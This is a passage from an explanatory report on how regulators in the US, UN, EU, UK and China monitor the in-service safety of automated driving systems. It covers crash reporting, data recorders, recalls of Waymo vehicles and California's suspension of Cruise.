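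The order doesn't require companies to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. A company with 60 crashes in 30 million miles has two crashes per million miles, while one with 20 crashes in 2 million miles has ten. The published reports would show only the crash counts, so the first company would look worse despite its lower crash rate.

Commenters asked NHTSA to make companies report mileage under the order, and NHTSA refused. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects and says it can request mileage when it investigates. This is reasonable for finding defects, since a single report was enough to start the Santa Monica investigation. But reliability in service is a rate, such as crashes per mile, and nobody can calculate it from the reports alone. Researchers have to get the mileage elsewhere, usually from the companies.

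Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they learn about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it learns of more. A driverless taxi company learns of nearly all its crashes, while the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. Comparing their crash reports would therefore tend to make driverless taxis look worse than they are.

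One crash can also appear several times, because companies file updates and more than one company may report it, so counting the rows in the older files gives the wrong number of crashes. NHTSA gives matching reports a common identifier, but this can be missing or wrong if a company has entered the vehicle's details incorrectly. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies labelled Level 2 systems as ADS, or the reverse.

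NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, after removing personal information, the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. Companies may also ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information:

- the version of the automated system
- whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD)
- the written account of what happened.

These are the fields outsiders would most need to study changes in reliability. Waymo's faulty school bus release, for example, was dated 20 August 2025. If a company withholds the software version and NHTSA publishes only the month, outsiders can't tell which of August's crashes happened before the release and which happened after it. Without the ODD field, they also can't tell whether a car crashed in conditions it was designed for or failed to detect that it was outside them.

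NHTSA receives the unredacted reports, so the redactions don't limit its investigators. Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA replies that federal law prevents it from releasing valid business secrets, but that it will keep reviewing what companies mark as confidential.

### Dangerous driving without a crash

The order covers only crashes, so it does not require companies to report dangerous violations in which nothing is hit. Waymo did not have to file an SGO report when its cars drove past loading school buses without hitting anyone, or when three of them entered a closed stretch of Highway 101. The order also does not require a report when a car blocks an ambulance.

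NHTSA can still investigate such events if it finds out about them. It opened the school bus investigation after a media report about the Atlanta car, as School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing* also recounts. Because companies did not have to report such violations, NHTSA had no count and had to estimate how common they were. Judging partly by the fleet's mileage, it concluded that there had probably been other similar incidents.

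Companies must also tell NHTSA about safety defects, even if no one has crashed, but they do so only after deciding that a defect exists. Waymo's engineers were investigating the rise in its vehicles passing school buses in October 2025, and the company filed its recall in December.

Some commenters wanted NHTSA to collect near misses too. The agency declined because of the extra work, and reporting each near miss individually would indeed take a lot of it. If the ratio of hard braking to crashes were the same as Li and colleagues found on California's local roads, 5,425 crashes a year would mean more than 20 million hard-braking reports. Monthly totals would be much less work. For example, a company whose software already searches its logs for violations could report how many loading school buses its cars met and how many they passed illegally.

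### California's disengagement reports

California has long had its own reporting rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars to report, within ten days, any collision that caused damage, injury or death. They also had to file an annual report of disengagements in which the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety.

People unofficially ranked companies by their annual reports, although the reports were poorly suited to this. For 2019, Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles. Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200. Baidu therefore ranked higher, but with only six events, its true rate could have been anywhere from one every 8,000 miles to one every 49,000, at 95 per cent confidence.

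Even with more data, the comparison would have meant little. Each company decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety, and a company testing on quiet suburban roads would need fewer of them than one testing in central San Francisco. The ranking also gave companies an incentive to tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over, since this could improve their figures. The reports covered only testing, not cars that were already carrying the public without a driver.

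The DMV's rules of April 2026 replaced disengagement reports with reports on more specific events, including system failures, hard braking and cars that become immobilised in traffic. Immobilised cars are better to count than takeovers, because they don't depend on a test driver's judgement and bystanders can also see them. Hard braking is more ambiguous, since a car sometimes has to brake hard to avoid a crash.

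California has also begun to record violations that don't end in a crash. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notices will undercount violations because an officer has to spot each one.

The state's reports may not last. NHTSA says it wants federal requirements to replace a "patchwork" of state ones, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants a national system that prohibits separate state and local reporting. A single system would save companies work, but if it kept the SGO's present scope, regulators would lose their routine reports of stranded cars.

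### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn other airlines' pilots.

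The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and other aviation staff. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn the industry about urgent hazards and put reports in a public database. The FAA generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

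The SGO works in almost the opposite way. Companies report to NHTSA, which can order a recall and publishes their names, and the order covers only crashes. A company therefore has little reason to volunteer a near miss, since reporting it could lead to an investigation and bad publicity.

Copying the aviation system directly would not suit driverless cars very well. That system relies on people describing what they saw and did, but the best record of a driverless car's near miss is in the operator's logs. Voluntary reports also can't show how often events happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported. A better model is another FAA programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, in which airlines pool flight data with identifying details removed. Analysts can then look for hazards that no single airline has enough flights to detect.

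With a similar pool for driverless cars, other developers could have learned the cause of Waymo's school bus fault in October 2025, two months before the recall report made it public. But Austin's school district could not have learned from a confidential pool whose cars were passing its buses. Aviation deals with this by keeping confidential reporting separate from mandatory reporting, and airlines must still notify the NTSB of accidents and serious incidents.

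## Approval rules that continue after release

In the United States, a crash triggers the federal reporting duty. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules under which a manufacturer would have to monitor its ADS for as long as it is in use and report certain failures to the authorities, even if there has been no crash. The rules' term for this is in-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR).

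The forum adopted two texts with much the same content because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU countries, the UK and Japan, recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 agreement.

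CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that carmakers wanted common rules because they feared that one country would block cars developed for another. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so they would make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

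### The audit, the safety case and the tests

According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley, the draft GTR requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system (SMS) that covers development, production, deployment and the years afterwards, with periodic internal and external audits.

An audit is good at finding gaps in procedure, such as Cruise's failure to alert anyone when its crash video was ready, but it is much less likely to reveal that the software can't recognise a person lying under the car.

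The manufacturer must also submit a safety case arguing that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk, and describe the ODD, including the types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. The driving requirements are general. For instance, the ADS must not cause a collision, and it must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. Sidley points out that the GTR sets no quantitative performance requirements.

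UN News reports that the ADS has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Measuring this requires somebody to decide what counts as competent driving. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a study in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving. Enough such opinions might yield a usable reference. Until an authority adopts one, a manufacturer proposes its own reference in the safety case and the authority decides whether to accept it.

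The UN's older regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, is more explicit about the limits of the comparison. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* notes that the regulation says an automated system can prevent only some of the collisions that a competent human driver could not prevent.

The evidence comes from tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible, and the authority judges whether the test environments are suitable. If the authority has doubts, it may ask for demonstrations or further tests.

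The requirements and assessments in Regulation No. 185 still don't fully match. In October 2026 the UK listed items in each that have no counterpart in the other, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the forum's working papers. The UK asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest of the regulation, simplify it or remove it. Until this is resolved, two authorities could check different things and both believe they had followed the regulation.

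### Which events a manufacturer must report

An annex to Regulation No. 185 lists the reportable occurrences and sorts them by type of report. The accompanying guidance document has one template for short-term reports, which deal with individual urgent events, and another for periodic reports.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the list includes failure to meet the regulation's own driving requirements, which goes well beyond American crash reporting. UN News reports that manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules, so driving past a loading school bus would probably be reportable even if the car came nowhere near a child.

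The drafters disagreed about whether to give "collision" as an example of such a failure, and one proposal was to delete it. There is a reasonable case for this, because a taxi waiting at a red light has met every requirement when another driver runs into the back of it. But without the example, manufacturers might treat too many collisions as somebody else's fault and leave them out of this category.

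Other events are reportable because of their severity. For these "critical occurrences", the rules tie reporting thresholds to the event data recorder, the device that already stores a few seconds of data when a car crashes. In ordinary cars it typically triggers when an airbag fires or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. That is a sensible way to detect a collision with another car, but a poor one for a collision with a person. If a car of mass *M* travelling at speed *v* hits a stationary pedestrian of mass *m* and carries them along, the car slows by

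Δ*v* = *v* × *m*/(*M* + *m*)

A 2,000 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by only 1.8 km/h. The car would have to be travelling at about 220 km/h for the impact alone to slow it by the 8 km/h that triggers the recorder. Chen and Hynd (2025) also warn in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that collisions with pedestrians and cyclists may not trigger it. A threshold based on the recorder therefore needs a separate criterion for injuries.

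Trucks have the same difficulty. A 40-tonne truck that hits a stationary 1.5-tonne car at 80 km/h slows by about 3 km/h, while the car is pushed to about 77 km/h. The UN regulation on recorders for heavy vehicles has no representative threshold for a change in speed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A European Commission proposal would clarify that manufacturers may, but need not, choose their own trigger for a critical occurrence.

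Associations of carmakers and their suppliers also objected to some of the alternatives, arguing in a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that a sudden deceleration or the vehicle's last stop is an unreliable sign of a crash. A truck brakes hard far more often than it crashes, so its recorder would fill up with ordinary driving. The associations preferred a trigger that detects the collision itself. Their point is sound, but if each truck maker sets its own trigger, an authority can't safely compare the number of reports it gets from each.

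TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy*, written for low-speed automated vehicles, suggests a simpler approach. It has five levels of collision, from slight contact that nobody reports to the police to serious injury or death. A person would have to classify some events, but a pedestrian collision could not be excluded merely because the pedestrian was light.

### Reporting a danger before it does harm

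A performance issue that poses an unreasonable risk to safety may be the most useful item on the list, because the manufacturer would have to report it before anyone is hurt, but it is also the hardest to define. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one proposed explanation. Under it, the ADS must have deviated, degraded or reached a limit in a way that affects its driving inside its ODD, and the underlying events must pose an unreasonable risk or go beyond expected variation.

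The same proposal would delete two examples from the guidance: an identified reduction in safety margins, and exposure to hazards above an overall threshold. Both are leading indicators that could reveal a problem early. Under the first example, a manufacturer should consider a report if its fleet's cars begin to pass cyclists with 20 per cent less room. Without that example, the manufacturer could more easily argue that the change is within expected variation.

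The guidance can't make up for a weak requirement because it explains the regulation "without introducing new obligations", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The European Commission proposed removing the word "expected" from one explanation of the SMS, in case readers took it for an obligation.

The European Commission has also been looking for leading indicators that authorities could use. In October, it presented the drafting group with research on a set of American recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers tested how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving. For a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous 88.3 per cent of the time, and time to collision did so 83.2 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right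 50 per cent of the time.

Such a measure is still a poor way to identify single events, because crashes are so rare that nearly all the clips it flagged would show ordinary driving. An authority would learn more from trends, such as changes in the share of clips flagged each month after a software release.

Op den Camp and de Gelder likewise say ISMR should give an early indication when the system's responses depart from those expected of the version that passed the approval tests. Suppose the approved version braked hard in 3 per cent of simulated cut-ins, and the fleet does so in 6 per cent of real ones. Even if nobody has crashed, either the simulator was wrong or the car has changed, and in both cases the evidence behind the approval is weaker.

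### After the report arrives

Under the 1958 agreement, the authority that granted an approval can require the manufacturer to correct its vehicles and can ultimately withdraw the approval. An authority in another country that finds a fault must raise it with the authority that granted the approval, but it can stop sales in its own country in the meantime. The GTR leaves enforcement to each country's law.

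The reports could also help other developers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum's working party on automated vehicles set up a task force in September on exchanging information about scenarios. Guidance on turning ISMR findings into test scenarios was still unfinished in April. If a manufacturer had to share the scene in which its car misjudged a loading bus, every other developer could run it in simulation. Developers would then get some of the benefit that airlines get from pooling their flight data, without the manufacturer being identified.

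But if authorities keep the reports confidential, the public will learn less than it does from American crash reports, which name the company.

### The data recorder

The rules require a data storage system for automated driving, so that an authority that doubts a manufacturer's account has a record of what the car did. Chen and Hynd, who advised the British government on the system's design, compare it to an aircraft's black box.

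It keeps two kinds of record. The first is a continuous log of time-stamped flags, which show when the ADS was in control, when it detected a collision or a severe fault, and when it began to bring the car to a stable stop. An investigator can use this log to establish whether the system or a person was driving. The second is more detailed data about the moments around a triggering event. This data can show how the ADS responded, so that the investigator can compare its behaviour with the claims in the safety case.

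Chen and Hynd sorted the possible data into "must haves" and "nice to haves", because recording everything would be expensive. They then checked the list against invented incidents to see whether an investigator could reconstruct each one.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the final edits to the GTR require visual images to be recorded from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Cruise's 14-second clip did not show its car dragging the pedestrian. A recorder built to the new rules might capture the dragging in a similar case if the car's attempt to pull over counted as a new event and started a new recording. The UK has asked for clearer rules on what to record and report after a car has stopped itself or left its ODD.

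Sidley explains that authorities must be able to retrieve the data through an electronic interface, in a standard format and with information from the manufacturer on how to interpret it. Without these requirements, an authority could hold the data and still depend on the manufacturer to explain it. But the recorder has the same limitation as the fleet monitoring. It stores what the ADS detected, so only the images would show a pedestrian the software missed.

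### Europe, Britain and China

Without waiting for the UN, the EU set rules for approving the ADS of fully automated vehicles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The Commission's research centre published a guide to the regulation, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues' *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (2024).

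The regulation's original text already contained the main elements of the UN rules, including an SMS audit and in-service reporting. It defines a critical occurrence as a collision, with the ADS engaged, that causes an injury needing medical attention, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold. The injury criterion would cover the pedestrian collision that the recorder misses. The manufacturer must report urgent occurrences to the authority within a month and send it a broader report every year. A month is a long time for a taxi fleet, since Waymo's cars, at their October 2025 rate, would drive more than eight million miles before the report was due.

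Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more weight on performance in use. It requires a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", to take responsibility for how the car drives. The car must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must be designed to make such cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government must monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and assess whether it is consistent with those principles. This is close to a legal duty to measure reliability in service, which neither the UN rules nor American law places on a government.

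The company can also face penalties under the Act when its car breaks a traffic law. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find the cause without assigning blame, and a company that hides safety information commits a crime. Much of the detail depends on secondary legislation, which, according to Chen and Hynd, the government was still working on in May 2025. In June 2025 the government planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026. Until those rules exist, nobody can judge the British system's deadlines or thresholds.

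China combines national and local rules. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* describes a split between city and national government in how data is recorded and shared. Under 2021 trial rules for road tests and demonstrations, a company must tell the local authorities within 24 hours of a crash that kills or seriously injures someone or wrecks a vehicle. Since January 2026, new types of car with automated driving have also needed a data recorder that meets a mandatory national standard.

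China has drafted a further standard for the ADS as a whole. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's delegate told the UN working party in January that the national rules follow the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions. One of these requires a car to cope without remote assistance. The UN texts may add a similar requirement, since the UK has suggested rules for how an ADS should perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

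| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Access to data | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Critical occurrences, failures to meet the driving requirements, performance issues that pose an unreasonable risk | Short-term or periodic report, depending on the occurrence | Data recorder with a standard format and electronic interface | Withdrawal of approval, and penalties under national law |
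| EU 2022/1426 (original text) | Collisions with injury, airbag deployment or serious damage, and other listed occurrences | Within a month if urgent, otherwise yearly | Data recorder and the manufacturer's yearly evidence | Withdrawal of approval, recall, fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle |
| UK Act of 2024 | Left to secondary rules and each authorisation | Left to secondary rules and each authorisation | Formal demands for information, and inspectors' investigations | Fines, suspension or loss of authorisation, prosecution for hiding safety information |
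| China's trial rules of 2021 | Death, serious injury or a wrecked vehicle | 24 hours | Data recorder, with data sharing at city and national level | Suspension of the trial |

China's deadline for serious crashes is by far the shortest, but it applies to the narrowest range of events. The UN's list is the only one in the table that clearly covers a dangerous weakness before it causes a collision, and it leaves the most to the manufacturer's judgement.

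### Management systems or fixed tests

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the new texts put less weight on fixed tests that a vehicle either passes or fails. They depend more on how the manufacturer manages safety, what it argues in its safety case and what it reports once the vehicles are in use. This is a considerable change for an industry used to crash tests that produce a numerical result.

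The argument for approval rules that continue after release is that a fixed test can't establish much about a driving system. Suppose an authority required a car to stop for a dummy stepping out on a track, 100 times out of 100. By the 3/*n* rule, a car that passed could still fail in up to 3 per cent of such encounters, which would be dreadful on a real street. The manufacturer could also tune the car for a test it knew in advance, and no set of tests would cover the long tail of rare situations.

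Carmakers are satisfied with the result. Their international association, OICA, told the forum that the texts bridge the two treaties and their different certification systems, and asked for more harmonisation. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, an academic who specialises in automated driving, welcomed rules that don't favour any technology or use.

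The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, was more reserved. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) argues that the rules are a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology", and that the true test will be experience on the road. The FIA also wants the law to make clear that users are not responsible while the system is driving.

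Much therefore depends on ISMR, the least developed part of the framework. As late as April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described safety assessment in use as conceptual and not yet operational. The periodic inspections that European cars already undergo were not designed for these systems, and a garage that can measure brake wear can't tell whether recently updated software yields to pedestrians.

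Combining judgement with mutual recognition creates a more serious problem. One manufacturer might claim in its safety case that its cars fail to yield once in 100,000 crossings, and another might claim once in 10,000. The regulation sets no numerical limit that would rule out the second rate. If one country's authority accepts it, the other countries that apply the regulation are supposed to recognise the approval.

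In January, Switzerland asked whether the powers that one paragraph gives to approval authorities would also apply to authorities in countries that receive an approved vehicle. The UK replied that only the authority granting the approval would have them. Manufacturers therefore have some reason to apply where assessors are least demanding or least experienced. The drafters left mutual recognition and thresholds for software updates, among other matters, until after June 2026.

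A small set of fixed tests would help here as a minimum standard, though not as proof of safety. It would give every authority the same starting point and keep out a plainly incompetent system, however good its paperwork. Koopman's objection to "absence of unreasonable risk" as a top-level claim also applies, since a manufacturer could satisfy every procedure in the regulation while applying a lower standard of safety than the public expects. Fixed tests wouldn't solve that problem, but published numbers for a few common encounters would at least show what standard an authority had accepted.

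The next round of drafting may go further in the opposite direction. The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", which would regulate how a company handles its data, develops its models and controls changes. One stated advantage is that companies would not need a new approval for each model update, which would be practical for a fleet with a new release every few weeks. But Waymo's school bus fault came from an update to how its software predicts other road users, and a company can follow a good process and still not think to test for such a fault.

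Japan has raised a different concern about AI. In an "end-to-end" system, a single model does everything from perception to deciding how to drive. When such a system makes a mistake, engineers may be unable to reproduce it or find its cause, but ISMR relies on the manufacturer doing both after each report. Japan wants the drafters to identify the problems before they consider new requirements.

Some disputes concern how the ADS deals with people and animals. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with a European road safety group, want stricter rules for handing control back to a person. Their proposals would require the ADS to reduce its control gradually and to bring the car to a stable stop if the person isn't suitably engaged when time runs out. The organisation Sentient Futures asked the drafters to count animals as road users. Some experts wondered whether a car would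 then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), and the group put off the decision.

### What applies now

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News had reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives member countries six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. A country can agree to the regulation but choose not to start applying it on that date.

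The EU's own regulation already applies. Britain has its Act but still needs the secondary rules, and China has its trial rules and recorder standard. The guidance document for the UN texts went to the forum's November session, and workshops on applying the texts began in October. Further amendments to the SMS and ISMR provisions are under discussion, so the first manufacturers to seek approval will work with rules that are still changing.

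The GTR has no direct legal force in any country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries are expected to start their own processes for adopting all or part of it, and to give the UN a written reason if they can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt it. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a requirement to argue that a car is free from unreasonable risk is neither.

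A bill introduced in Congress in February, the SELF DRIVE Act, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace many state rules. NHTSA is also updating its guidance for developers, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment. The UN rules cover largely the same subjects. NHTSA's guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until at least 31 July 2027.

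## Recalls, permit restrictions and suspensions

NHTSA does not license automated driving systems, so it cannot withdraw a licence when a system performs badly. Its main power is to make the manufacturer recall the system. A state that issues permits, as California does, can limit where the cars drive or take them off the road.

### From an incident to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation screens crash reports, complaints and news stories. If it suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation and sends the manufacturer detailed questions about how often the problem has occurred and why. The office needs little evidence to open an investigation. It opened the one in Santa Monica, which covers an estimated 3,067 cars, because of one crash report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

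The office can then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, in which staff may test vehicles and collect much more data. If they find a safety defect, they ask the manufacturer for a recall. A manufacturer that refuses faces a formal decision, a public meeting and possibly an order, which it can challenge in court. Few cases get that far, because manufacturers usually file a recall first. If NHTSA later doubts that the recall's remedy or scope is adequate, it opens a recall query, as it has done with Waymo over school buses.

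Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, went through every stage. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021, after crashes into stationary emergency vehicles, and upgraded it in June 2022. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, and NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024. The first three stages took 28 months. An operator that updates its software every six weeks would release about 20 versions in that time, so the version that caused the first incidents would have been replaced long before the recall.

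American courts have held since the 1970s that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal use. This test works for wheels, because investigators can count how many have cracked. But if a software release has a fault, every car running it has that fault, including cars that have never encountered the situation that triggers it. Waymo therefore reports in its filings that 100 per cent of the cars are defective, even when only a few have malfunctioned.

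A manufacturer has five working days to notify NHTSA once it has determined that a safety defect exists. The time it spends reaching that decision doesn't count. Seven Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones on 18 May 2026. The company's Safety Board took up the matter on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on a recall on 8 June. NHTSA dates Waymo's report 12 June, within the limit but more than three weeks after the incidents.

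### When the company owns every car

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners, and dealers make the repair. Many owners never bring their cars in. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it has no outside owners to notify. It can update every car within days or weeks and check that each one has received the update.

A company can finish the repair before it files a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo cars that could drive into gates, chains and similar barriers because their software was older than the release of 7 November 2024. Waymo filed the recall on 12 May 2025, six months after that release and a year after NHTSA began investigating such collisions.

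| Filed | Hazard | Vehicles | Remedy when Waymo filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Finished |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Finished |
| May 2026 | Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Restriction only |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Restriction, with software to follow |
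| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Restriction only |
| November 2026 | Misjudging manual traffic control | 4,488 | Finished |

A recall that repairs nothing still has some use because it puts the company's account of the fault on the public record, with dates, and commits the company to a remedy that NHTSA can question later. Almost everything the public knows about the August 2025 software release with the school bus fault comes from the recall report. That report is also the only formal notice for passengers and pedestrians, who bear the risk but would not receive a recall letter because they do not own the vehicles.

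The weakness of the recall process is that the company decides which corrections amount to a recall. Because every software release fixes something, an operator could describe a safety repair as a routine improvement. NHTSA can challenge that description only if it knows about the fault.

Waymo filed three of its four 2026 recalls before it had a final remedy. For the flooding recall, it offered only its weather restriction and updated maps. NHTSA accepted the filing but marked it "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report describing a permanent remedy. A narrower operational design domain (ODD) can thus serve as a temporary repair. Filing this early is better for the public than filing six months after the fix, because outsiders learn of the hazard while vehicles still have it.

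When a company recalls the same cars repeatedly, the total number of recalled vehicles can overstate how many cars were affected. *Waymo Llc Safety Recalls*, a list compiled from federal data, shows 13,057 vehicles in six recalls from 2024 to August 2026. Waymo had only about 4,000 cars, so many were counted several times.

### How California suspended Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used its strongest powers in October 2023, after a self-driving Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian. The DMV based its decision as much on what Cruise told officials afterwards as on the crash.

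Cruise staff met NHTSA, the DMV and other authorities the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel's inquiry. The staff planned to play the full video and let officials see the dragging for themselves. In at least three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the rest from another agency. The DMV got the full recording on 13 October. Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

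On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public, with immediate effect and no end date. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, in the version current in September 2024, provides for 30 days' written notice, but the DMV can act at once when safety requires it. Cruise could still test with a driver at the wheel.

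The California Public Utilities Commission then fined Cruise $112,500. In September 2024 NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required at least two years of extra reporting. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Quinn Emanuel had earlier blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but had not found that staff set out to deceive them.

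The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. It never resumed driverless rides for the public, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would still need.

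### Smaller penalties since April 2026

The DMV's April 2026 rules give it more options between doing nothing and suspending a company. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, explains that the DMV can revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury, or an "imminent hazard". The rules don't define unreasonable risk, so the DMV has wide discretion and companies can't be sure where the limit is.

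The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour through a "Preliminary Information Notice". It gets further evidence from police notices of noncompliance, which companies must respond to within 72 hours. Repeated or serious violations can lead to limits on a fleet's size or routes, according to Particle.news' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks*. An operator whose cars drive into a closed emergency zone can face a restriction or suspension, depending on the circumstances, according to Automotive Fleet.

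Companies need the DMV's approval for seven kinds of change to their permits, including a change in the days of operation. Each can require more test miles and an updated safety case. The DMV can also change permits itself, and in November it used that power to take Waymo's cars off the freeways.

### Into closed lanes, twice in one year

Waymo's first freeway recall followed six incidents in Phoenix in April and the seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merging lanes.

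Press reports differ on how many cars the recall covered. *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones* describes the 3,871 recalled vehicles as apparently Waymo's entire American fleet, but NHTSA's copy of the filing limits the recall to cars with the fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver.

That version, dated 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. An amended version dated 2 July, also published by NHTSA, lists Waymo's changes. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June.

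Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update. The return was probably gradual, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) did not report it until 29 July.

The remedy failed before the end of the year. Rivers reports from the November recall documents that Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. These presumably include the three cars' entry into the closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, which Potter dates to 5 November in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

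On 6 November another Waymo car met a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where highway patrol officers were driving slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. The car tried to pass them, briefly using the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The car had failed to recognise what the police were doing. There were no cones present, so this failure may have a different cause from misreading cones.

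The DMV added the freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November, and the public heard about it six days later. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman said the incidents had happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed earlier incidents on 18 May. He called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard", which is one of the grounds for revoking a permit, so the DMV seems to have had the power to go further than a restriction.

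The order applies only in California, but Waymo paused freeway service elsewhere as well. Its cars had been using freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo told Paoletto that it wanted to evaluate its performance.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each for 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. One covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on the remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the incident behind the other recall. A car followed an officer's directions at a junction, something then temporarily blocked the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished the update for this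 recall on 6 November, 13 days before it filed.

### What it takes to get back on the freeway

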